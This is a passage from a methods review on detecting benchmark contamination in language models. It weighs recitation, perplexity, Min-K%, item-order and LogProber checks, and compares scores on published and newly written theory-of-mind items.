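When the training data is secret, outsiders have to test the model for signs that it saw the benchmark. A model that saw the benchmark often enough may be able to reproduce parts of it. Even if it can't, it may predict the benchmark's wording better than similar text it wasn't trained on. Both are evidence of exposure, but neither shows how many points that exposure added to the model's score.

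### Finishing, recognising and restoring items

The simplest check gives the model the start of a test item and asks for the rest. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), the prompt also names the dataset and asks the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. An exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the item if the ending is too specific to guess. But if a story opens with Sally putting a marble in her basket and going for a walk, the next sentence is fairly obvious, and a model that writes it may know only the plot. A miss is also hard to interpret, because a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

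The same two researchers' *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) tests whether a model can recognise an item rather than recall it. Another model first rewrites the item four times, changing single words while keeping the meaning. The model under test must then pick the original from a list of options. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list regardless of content, so the quiz has two rounds. In the first, the options are the four rewrites and "none of the above". Since the original is absent, the model's choices show which positions it avoids. In the second round, the original replaces a rewrite in one of those positions.

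Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, who applied the quiz to a benchmark of tax-law cases, spell out the correction for lucky guesses:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it chose the same position when the original was absent. If a model chose position B 10% of the time in the first round and picks the original there 46% of the time in the second, κ is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.40. The lowest and highest κ across the unpopular positions form the reported range for the contamination level.

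A model can also pick the original because it sounds more natural than the rewrites. If the rewrites have Sally placing her marble in a "hamper" or a "pannier", "basket" is the more natural word. Running the same quiz on newly written stories would show how much of κ comes from style.

For multiple-choice tests, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues proposed hiding an answer option. Reddy and Karmakar ran this check on 513 MMLU questions with six models. They hid one wrong option, told the model which answer was correct and asked for the missing text. On average, the models restored 14.2% of the hidden options word for word. Reddy and Karmakar stress a much higher figure, 72.5% of questions, but it also counts replies that share only half their tokens with the hidden option and questions in which the model could fill in one missing word. Models can often infer a missing word from context. For example,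 a model given a story about Sally's marble can complete "Where will Sally look for her ...?" without having memorized the question.

Even 14.2% is probably too high an estimate of verbatim memory. Reddy and Karmakar assume that a model that had not seen the test would restore almost nothing exactly, but the options in some MMLU questions are every combination of two verdicts (true and true, true and false, and so on), so a model can work out the hidden option from the other three. DeepSeek-R1 never restored an option or a word exactly, while each of the other models restored at least half of the words. In another experiment, it answered only 29% of MMLU questions correctly, barely above guessing. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as memory spread over many fragments, but it seems more likely that the scoring failed to extract the final answer from the model's long reasoning.

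The masked-option check's usefulness for a social test depends on the answer options. SocialIQa's wrong answers are short free phrases, so it would be hard to explain how a model could reproduce one exactly without having seen it. In a false-belief item, the missing option is usually just the other container in the story, which a model could infer without having seen the item.

### Letting a base model run on

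A completion test gives the model part of the benchmark item whose memorization is being tested. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved questions followed by a new one, and they cut off the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues let the model keep generating, up to a limit of between 256 and 4,096 tokens depending on the benchmark. The model then follows the pattern of the prompt and writes more questions. Qin and colleagues compared these with the rest of the benchmark's test set, leaving out everything that had appeared in the prompt.

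The matching rule counts a benchmark item as leaked only if a single generated item contains the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing are ignored, but a paraphrase doesn't count, nor does a working program that differs from the reference solution.

The researchers tested four open base models of similar size on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of leaked items in four of the benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last two columns give the average score over all 20 benchmarks, first as measured and then with leaked items marked wrong. The researchers call the second average the Anti-Hack score.

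| Model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

In one run, the ERNIE model answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote out the next 15 questions in the test set, in order. Fourteen matched completely, including the correct answers. ERNIE and Xiaomi's model also both reproduced a HumanEval problem, including the original's misspelling "examble". It is very hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test.

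Baidu had released the model on 5 November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) that Baidu's own evaluation compared the model with the same three rivals and put it ahead in several areas. The model also ranks first in the evaluation by Qin and colleagues, but it drops to last place when they mark the leaked items wrong.

Even for the ERNIE model, leakage varies between benchmarks. The model reproduced most of GSM8K but not one full item from MATH-500, another mathematics test. Some of the low figures reflect the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, but its reference solutions may differ. The ERNIE model reproduced 98.8% of the problem statements in HumanEval+, yet only 6.1% of the items count as leaked under the strict rule. If reproducing the question is enough to count as a leak, the model's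 average falls further, to 60.93.

The matches on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns and blanks refer to, are doubtful for a different reason. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including the two that reproduced little else. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so somebody gets the "easier" cases in one sentence and the "harder" cases in the other. A model given one twin can write the other without having seen it, and Qin and colleagues say that these matches should not count as evidence of leakage. They still mark the items wrong in the averages, which lowers each model's average by 0.5 to 0.6 points, about a third of the total drop for DeepSeek's model.

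No benchmark in the suite is a dedicated social test. WinoGrande has many sentences about people, and HellaSwag, on which the strict rule found nothing, is about how everyday scenes continue, but neither tests theory of mind. The results therefore give no direct evidence that the ERNIE model was trained on SocialIQa or a false-belief test, but they make it unwise to assume that it wasn't. The weights of all four models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the same check on SocialIQa.

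### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The Anti-Hack score is the number of items that the model answers correctly and does not recite, divided by the total number of items. It assumes that the model could not have solved any recited item without having memorized it. This makes the score a useful penalty for a leaderboard but far too harsh as an estimate of inflation. Comparing the ERNIE model's score on all items with its score on those it did not recite gives the estimated performance gain, the measure used in searches of training data.

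| Benchmark | Items recited | Score on all items | Anti-Hack score | Score on items not recited | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 1.3 points |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% | 4.7 points |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 9.0 points |

On OpenBookQA, the model recited 427 of the 500 questions and answered 71 of the other 73 correctly. The Anti-Hack score subtracts 84 points, but the model's accuracy on the unrecited questions suggests that recitation added only about one. DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% without reciting any OpenBookQA items, so a model of this size can score high without recitation. Recitation seems more likely to have inflated scores on GPQA, where the ERNIE model did about as well on the questions it didn't recite as the other three models did on the whole test, at 48% to 51%.

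The comparison can also err in the other direction and underestimate the gains, because it needs a clean subset and the model may have seen items it didn't recite. A file that contained 85% of a test set very likely contained all of it, so the remaining items may have raised the score too. The ERNIE model's average without leakage is probably between 68.55 and 85.17, and on most benchmarks nearer the top than the Anti-Hack score suggests.

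### Hidden tests and bug fixes

Recall can also appear while an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, is working. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment by R40 Research on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. They checked whether models stated grading rules that appeared in neither their instructions nor the output of their tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the models were asked to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. In R40's original experiment, K3.1 kept following a remembered rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

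This evidence is less conclusive than a model reciting a test set, because an automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule and a model could guess some of the rules. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that a hidden test uses to check a Bach-style chorale, but harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the same four voices.

The best-known case of this kind concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an automated process in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per bug to draw memorized details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct fix, so a second model checked that it had not revealed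 it.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the problem and the correct change to a rule for usernames. Given a fragment of the task description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the human programmer had added. In another task, the hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning included this detail, which came from public release notes, and the software version that introduced it.

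OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model remembers. Some examples are also weaker than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them, which OpenAI presents as recall of the fix, but the fix deleted those lines. A model could have learned them from the project's earlier public code without seeing the fix or the benchmark. The source may not matter much for interpreting a score, since knowledge of the project's later history helps either way. It does matter for preventing leakage, because keeping the benchmark's own files out of training would not remove the project's code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

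### Memory of the false-belief stories

The evidence for social tests is thinner. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of a Sally–Anne test with its answer. Both included Sally, Anne, the marble, the basket and the box, and gave the right answer. The wording differed from the original, and GPT-4 added that Sally goes for a walk.

Chen and colleagues offer this as a simple check for contamination, and it does show that the models had been exposed to the test. But any psychology student could do what the models did. The result shows familiarity with the test's script and can't establish whether the models had stored a particular printed version.

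Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *XToM*, went further with two checks on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in five languages. They were building a multilingual benchmark from three English ones: ToMi; FANToM, which asks what the participants in a conversation know and believe; and NegotiationToM, which asks about the aims of people bargaining over camping supplies. In the first check they asked for an example item by the test's name, 100 times per language. In the second they gave the first sentence of each of 100 stories and asked for an exact continuation. People then compared the replies with the benchmark. The counts for ToMi were:

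| Check | Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an example | DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 33 | 23 | 25 | 18 |
| Give an example | GPT-4o | 36 | 34 | 25 | 9 | 13 |
| Finish the story | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the story | GPT-4o | 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

For FANToM and NegotiationToM, every count was zero.

The ToMi counts are hard to interpret because they don't separate replies that matched the pattern of ToMi stories from replies that matched actual items. Chan and colleagues report both kinds. ToMi's stories come from templates, so a model that knows the template will sometimes produce a real item by accident, much as a model can write the second half of a WinoGrande pair. The matches in other languages fit this explanation. ToMi is in English, and Chan and colleagues translated it themselves, so a match in Japanese probably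 comes from the pattern or from a remembered English story, not from memorised Japanese. Still, completing 10 or 12 of 100 English stories after one sentence is a lot for coincidence, and both models seem likely to have been exposed to ToMi.

The zeros make heavy memorisation of these two datasets unlikely, but they don't rule out lighter exposure. Chan and colleagues are therefore too confident in concluding from them that contamination may not be a primary concern in their benchmark. The FANToM conversations average more than 600 English words, so a model could see the dataset several times and still fail to continue a conversation exactly from one sentence. Each check also used a single wording of the prompt, whereas OpenAI allowed 15 turns of varied questioning for each bug.

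### Perplexity and Min-K%

A model can retain a trace of a text even when it can't recite the text. Because a language model assigns a probability to every token, researchers with access to these probabilities can look for that trace directly. Using such signals to tell whether a text was in the training data is called membership inference.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N:

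perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it) )

Perplexity is one when a model gives every token a probability of one, and it is higher for text the model predicts less well. But a model can predict text well without having been trained on it. "She puts it in the box and goes outside" consists of words and phrases that are very common in any model's training data. Most stories written for children are similarly predictable, so a low perplexity on a false-belief test is weak evidence that the test was in the training data.

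Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the most surprising tokens. A new text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, such as an unusual name, while a memorised text should contain fewer. The method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K% = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it), summed over the tokens in E

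where E is the set of least likely tokens and |E| is their number. Suppose two passages of ten tokens each have a mean log-probability of −1.6, which makes their perplexity the same, about 5. In the first, every token has a log-probability of −1.6. In the second, eight tokens have −0.5 and two have −6. With k at 20, the first passage gets −1.6 and the second −6, so the method considers the first more likely to have been in the training data.

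The score means little without a threshold, and to set one, researchers need texts that they know were or weren't in the model's training data. Early tests used Wikipedia pages about events from before the model was trained as members and pages about later events as non-members. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership, so a method can look good by detecting the date. For example, a page about a 2023 election has names and phrases to which an older model assigns low probability whether or not it trained on similar pages. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that when members and non-members came from the same sources, the leading methods did little better than guessing on most kinds of pretraining text. A model usually trains on a given page once or a few times among trillions of tokens, and the page shares many phrases with others in the training data.

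Min-K% is a poor tool for deciding whether a particular social story was in the pretraining data. The classic stories are even harder to test, because every well-known version is old enough to have been in the data, and a newly written comparison story will differ in date and style.

### How later training hides the traces

Heavy exposure can leave much stronger traces. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training data of small models (34 to 344 million parameters). With just one copy, nearly all the models predicted the test better than the estimated limit for unlimited training on clean data.

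That seems to contradict the poor record of membership inference, and Schaeffer and colleagues note a tension with earlier work. The test set's share of the training data may explain part of the difference. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest of these models trained on about 6.9 billion, so one copy was 0.02% of its data. In Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, that share would be more than 800 times smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the average over 5,000 problems, which can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one of them.

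In the same experiments, training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training questions made models trained on more than ten copies worse at predicting the test set, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always writes its most probable next token, and higher temperatures add randomness. Raising the temperature from zero to one roughly halved the scores of models with little exposure but divided those of heavily exposed models by up to 40. A low temperature, which Qin and colleagues used, is therefore better for finding memorised text.

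Training a model to reason at length can also weaken the signs of an earlier leak. A reasoning model may then pass a memory check that its base model would fail, so the base model is the better one to check when the developer has published both.

### The order of the items

Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that needs no comparison texts. If the items in a benchmark are independent of each other, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. A model that trained on the file may find the published order more probable, because each item helps it to predict the next. The researcher joins the items into one long text, computes its probability, then shuffles the items and repeats the calculation many times:

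p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If two of 99 shuffles are at least as probable under the model as the published order, p is 3/100. If the items are interchangeable, a model that never saw the test would produce a p-value this low at most 3% of the time. The p-value doesn't measure the probability that the test leaked or how much a leak raised the score. The ERNIE model's memory of the order is visible without statistics, because it recited the OpenBookQA questions in the order of the file.

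The test suits SocialIQa, with its thousands of questions, better than the classic psychology tasks. Three stories have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below about 1/6 even if the model has memorised the set perfectly. The test also assumes that items are interchangeable, which can be false if a battery groups its stories by type or puts the versions of each scenario side by side. A model might then assign the published order a higher probability simply because it is tidier.

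A leak can also escape detection. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) points out that shuffling weakens the signal from item order, paraphrasing can defeat a perplexity check, and replacing the wrong options can defeat a test that asks the model to reproduce them. None of these changes requires an intent to cheat. For example, a website that presents quiz questions in random order would remove the item-order signal.

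### LogProber and the psychology items

*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) presents a test for whether a model has memorized short items like those used in psychology. It checks how well the model predicts the wording of the question, not the answer, because a model can be confident in an answer it worked out rather than remembered. For example, a capable model will be almost certain which digit comes next in 178178178 even if it has never seen the sequence. It is much less likely to predict the wording of a question it has never seen.

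LogProber tracks the total surprise as the model reads the question. After t tokens this is:

S_t = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it), summed over the first t tokens

S_t keeps rising on a new question but flattens on a memorised one soon after the model has enough words to identify the text, because it can then predict the rest. The method sorts the values and computes an area that is small when the curve flattens early. The logarithm of this area is the Safe Score, and a score below 1 suggests that the model was trained on the question. Yax and colleagues chose this threshold because it worked in nearly all their experiments.

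The researchers tested Llama 1 for memory of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven riddles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The model's average Safe Score was −0.40 on the original riddles and 2.64 on new versions written after its training, such as one about a scarf and a hat. The old and new riddles also differ in style, so this gap alone is weak evidence that the model remembered the originals. For better evidence, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new riddles with their answers, including each one 30 times among 52,000 other examples. Its average score was then −0.83, compared with 2.98 for a model fine-tuned without the riddles.

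The next experiment trained the model on the questions and the answers separately. After training on the questions alone, the model looked heavily contaminated but answered no better than before. After training only to produce the answers, it answered well, but LogProber found no contamination. LogProber can therefore detect exposure that hasn't raised the score and miss exposure that has. The missed cases matter in practice because developers often train instruct models to predict only the reply, not the request. A test that leaks through a collection like FLAN could raise the score without making the model better at predicting the question's wording.

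An alternative called CDD samples many answers and treats a lack of variety as a sign of contamination. It can detect training on answers alone, but it mistakes competence for memory. In a comparison on MMLU, it flagged even the questions that the researchers had kept out of fine-tuning. LogProber identified contamination with over 98% accuracy across the MMLU and programming experiments. These experiments favoured LogProber because the model had trained on questions and answers together. Yax and colleagues did not test near copies, which are the main worry with false-belief stories. LogProber also needs the probability of each word in the prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

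### What a positive or negative result licenses

If a model writes out a long, unpredictable item with its answer, a reader can conclude that it trained on that item or a close copy. If it recites many items in order, the reader should assume that it saw the whole file, including the items it did not recite. The OpenBookQA figures show that neither finding is enough to determine how much the leak inflated the model's score. A suspicious perplexity, Min-K% score or Safe Score is weaker evidence. It is a reason to look further, and it is stronger if the same method gives normal results on unseen texts of similar date, length and style.

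A negative result rules out only the kind of memory that the check could have found. Yax and colleagues suggest that if a question-based and an answer-based method both find nothing, it is reasonable to conclude that the model was not contaminated on that item. This may hold for copies of the item, but it doesn't cover retellings, on which they did not test their method, or traces that later training has weakened. A negative result is stronger evidence if it comes from a base model at low temperature, tested with several prompt formats and with items long enough to be recognisable. A few failed requests to a commercial chatbot are very weak evidence that the model has not memorised the test.

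## Comparing published items with newly written ones

A memory check can show that a model saw a test, but not how much of its score depends on that. To find out without the training data, researchers can write new items that follow the same logic as the published ones but have different people, objects and settings. A model cannot have memorised a story written after its training ended. If it does well on the published items and worse on the new ones, familiarity may be the reason, but the new items may also be harder. Researchers therefore also give both sets to people to compare their difficulty.

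### Two drops and the difference between them

Let M be the model's accuracy and H the accuracy of people:

excess drop = (M on old items − M on new items) − (H on old items − H on new items)

Suppose a model gets 92% of the published items right and 84% of the new ones, while people get 90% and 87%. The model loses 8 points and people lose 3, so at most 5 points are due to the model's familiarity with the published items.

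The 5 points are an upper limit because the subtraction removes only the difficulty that people and models share. A new story might contain an unclear "she" that people resolve without noticing but the model gets wrong, and that mistake would count towards the 5 points. But if the new items happen to suit models better than people, the true effect is larger than this limit.

Script familiarity does not affect the excess drop. A model that knows only the usual answer to a false-belief story gets both the published and the new stories right, so its excess drop is zero.

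The design also needs many items. With 100 in each set, the model's 8-point drop has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Most classic social tests have around ten items.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

The best-known use of new items is in mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to match GSM8K. People wrote all the problems, working from three GSM8K examples and a required number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 of those also passed a quality audit. The team then discarded 170 of the remaining problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

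The two sets look very alike. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. The sample is too small to establish a difference that small, and the number of problems solved in 15 minutes can't be used directly in the formula. But the result gives no reason to think that the new problems are harder.

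The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of early 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which links part of the drop to exposure to the benchmark. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so most of its GSM8K score reflected ability, though the score was somewhat inflated.

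The leading models' developers may have cleaned their data better, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. All these models have since been superseded. Current models may have trained on GSM1k as well as the original benchmark, because the team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

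New items must also be as clear as the old ones. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at Apple, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when each problem included an added sentence that was meant to be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that at first showed a similar drop. But many of the added sentences were not clearly irrelevant, such as one that gave a second price for the same goods. GPT-5.5 judged the added sentence truly irrelevant in 117 of the 945 problems. On those, the drops were between 0 and 2 points and none was distinguishable from zero, though a sample this small could miss a small effect.

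### The battery of Strachan and colleagues

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) applied the design to social tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five tests: false belief, irony, faux pas, hinting and strange stories. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a separate chat containing all of that test's items. The human sample was 250 people, about 50 for each test. Follow-up experiments, including one in which 757 people received altered false-belief stories, brought the total number of human participants to 1,907. The irony items were not openly available, so the team wrote new items only for the other four tests.

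| Test | Published items | New items | Change for people on new items | Change for models on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 4 | 3 | Nearly perfect on both | Nearly perfect on both |
| Faux pas | 10 | 5 | About 10 points better | GPT-3.5 about 10 points worse; no significant change for the others |
| Hinting | 10 | 6 | About 10 points better | LLaMA2-70B about 20 points better; no significant change for the others |
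| Strange stories | 8 | 4 | No significant change | No significant change |

These changes are almost certainly differences in the share of points, and the table lists them as such. The paper labels them as Z values, but a Z statistic of 0.10 could never be significant.

On the hinting test, the new items were easier for both people and LLaMA2-70B. Familiarity with the published items would have had the opposite effect, so Strachan and colleagues attributed the change to difficulty. GPT-3.5's result is less clear. Its score rose by only about 3 points on the new items, which the paper reports as no difference, while people gained about 10. A model with no advantage on the old items should have gained something too. The formula gives −3 − (−10), or an excess drop of 7 points. Chance could easily produce a drop that size with six new items, but similar scores on old and new items could still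 be a sign of familiarity when people found the new items easier.

GPT-3.5 was the only model to do worse on the new faux pas items. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and Jill has only just bought them. The team scored only the question of whether the speaker knew, and the correct answer is always no. The formula gives GPT-3.5 an excess drop of 10 − (−10), or 20 points, the largest in the study. But GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every published story except one, so its whole score on them was probably less than 20 points, and familiarity with those stories probably can't explain the full excess drop.

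Strachan and colleagues also doubt that familiarity explains the drop, since GPT-3.5 did so badly on the originals. Nearly all of the two GPT models' mistakes on this question were replies that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 replies stated that the speaker knew. A small change in how often GPT-3.5 gave a definite answer could explain the whole drop. GPT-3.5 may also have memorized the one published story it got right, though that story might just have been easier.

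Two features of the procedure weaken the comparison. The 15 chats measure how stable a model's answers are, but they all use the same few stories. With five new faux pas items, one odd story can move the score by 20 points however many chats the researchers run. Each chat also presented the published items first and the new ones last. In a separate analysis of the irony test, GPT-3.5 made more errors early in a chat than later. If that happened on the other tests, practice could have hidden a drop in performance on the new items. People answered in the same order, but the subtraction corrects for practice only if practice helps people and models equally.

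For GPT-4, the hinting and strange-stories results are mild evidence against a large boost from memorised items. Strachan and colleagues consider new items a convincing control for these open-ended tests but a weak one for false belief and faux pas, where every item has the same structure. Perfect scores on three more stories with the standard plot therefore don't rule out an effect of script familiarity.

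### Rewritten stories and a single score for children

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on three versions of each story: the original, one with different surface details such as names and objects, and one with a completely new situation that kept only the type of mental state. The tests were Sally–Anne, a harder "second-order" version that asks what one character thinks another believes, and seven strange stories.

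On the strange stories, the larger models trained to follow instructions scored about the same on all three versions, while the scores of two small ones, Flan-T5 and Falcon-7B, fell a lot. In the second-order test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above the children on the original story but substantially below them on the completely new one.

The drop on the new second-order story looks like a clear effect of familiarity with the published version, but the new story may also have been harder. The paper compares all three versions with one average score from 37 seven- and eight-year-olds, so the results can't show whether children found the new story harder too. That average was only 0.225 out of 1, partly because the children had to read the story on a screen, type the answer and explain it. A model scoring well below that level got almost nothing right. Each version also appears to be a single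 story worth three points, so one confusing sentence in the new story could have caused the whole drop.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast between the tests. Books and forums are full of irony, white lies and jokes, so training text contains many examples of what the strange stories test. Tracking who saw what depends less on language, and models may learn it less well from text. This would explain the results even if no items had leaked. The team also used an unpublished test in which children and models judge statements about, for example, what Helen thought Sam believed. Of the models trained to follow instructions, only GPT-4, which has also since been superseded, did consistently well on it, so the best model of the time could handle at least one test it had not seen.

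### Forty new tasks with controls

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) left out the published stories. Half of his 40 tasks are unexpected-contents stories, and the other half are stories in which something changes place. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the first versions in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021.

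Each task has eight scenarios. In one, Sam finds a closed bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". In three true-belief controls, Sam believes correctly because she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The other four scenarios are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each scenario has one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly. The chance of doing this by guessing between the two words is 1 in 65,536.

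The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the others). GPT-3.5 and an older model, davinci-003, solved 20%. These models have since been superseded. Davinci-003 had solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% after reviewers asked for changes to the stories, and 20% once the controls counted toward the score. The stories were new at every stage, so leaked items can't explain the 70-point fall. Much of the early score must have come from shortcuts that work even on false-belief stories the model hasn't seen before. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%.

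The study didn't test any model on the published stories, so it can't show how scores differ between published and new items. It also has no human scores on the new tasks. Its comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds, whose performance the model matched, relies on 178 earlier studies of children, most of which scored answers less strictly.

Kosinski argues that even a model that had seen similar stories would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and reversed versions. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist, replied early on by altering two of the tasks, and davinci-003 failed the altered versions. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls exclude simple rules of thumb but want tests of other explanations, such as learned associations. They seem right to want these tests. Forty varied tasks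 make it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting answers, but a model could learn from ordinary text that people who look inside a bag know what it contains, and apply this without having seen any of the tests.

### StorySim: leakage or difficulty?

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) replaced human writers with a program, StorySim. It takes a plan that specifies the characters, a map of connected rooms and a few fixed events, and fills in the rest at random. A typical question is where Bob thinks Alice is after she has moved without his knowledge. The program can produce as many stories as a researcher wants, and they are very unlikely to have been in the training data.

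GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, both now superseded, scored 100% when the program reproduced the Sally–Anne setup in five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Getachew and Saparov conclude that Sally–Anne is no longer a good test of theory of mind.

The gap could come from leakage, from script familiarity or from the random stories being harder. The paper has no human scores for this pair of tests, but a useful substitute is its result from twelve students, who answered 50 StorySim questions each, apparently on much longer stories, and got 96% right. If adults get Sally–Anne right every time, their scores fall by about 4 points on the generated stories. Subtracting this from the models' drops leaves 25 − 4 = 21 points for GPT-4 and 13 − 4 = 9 for R1, so difficulty for people explains rather little of the gap.

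Difficulty for models could explain much more. Sally–Anne has one object and two places, while the generated stories follow people through several rooms, so there are more wrong answers to choose from. Some errors may not be about belief. In the longer stories, GPT-4's most common mistake was to reply that it had too little information, and R1 often ran out of space before it reached an answer. The Sally–Anne score also comes from effectively one short story, which a capable model could get right every time without having memorised it.

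A third set of stories that kept the five Sally–Anne events in the same order but changed the names, objects and rooms would help to separate the explanations. If accuracy fell, the models probably remembered the particular story. If it stayed at 100%, the advantage would have to come from the plot, either because the models knew it or because it is easy. Asking plain questions about who went where in the random stories would then show how much of the remaining gap was a failure to follow events. As it stands, the experiment shows that success on Sally–Anne does not carry over fully to other stories about belief, but it does not show that leakage raised the Sally–Anne score.

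The paper's 2026 revision adds newer models and also includes the plain question, though with stories of 100 events. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did far worse when asked what one character thinks another believes than when asked about the same movements without mention of belief. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4 by only 9 points on the belief question. No published test has a matching set of 100-event stories, so these scores show a weakness on new material but can't be used to estimate how much scores on old material are inflated.

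### Correcting for difficulty without people

Human scores are expensive to collect, and people and models may find different things hard. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models, rather than people, as the comparison group. It predicts a model's expected score on the old benchmark from its score on a new one.

The researchers first give both benchmarks to a set of reference models, 20 in their case plus one that guesses at random. They rank the scores on each benchmark and pair those with the same rank, so the tenth-best score on the new benchmark goes with the tenth-best on the old. A smooth curve through the pairs, H, then converts a score on the new benchmark into an expected score on the old one. The estimated effect for model M is:

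δ = score of M on the old benchmark − H(score of M on the new benchmark)

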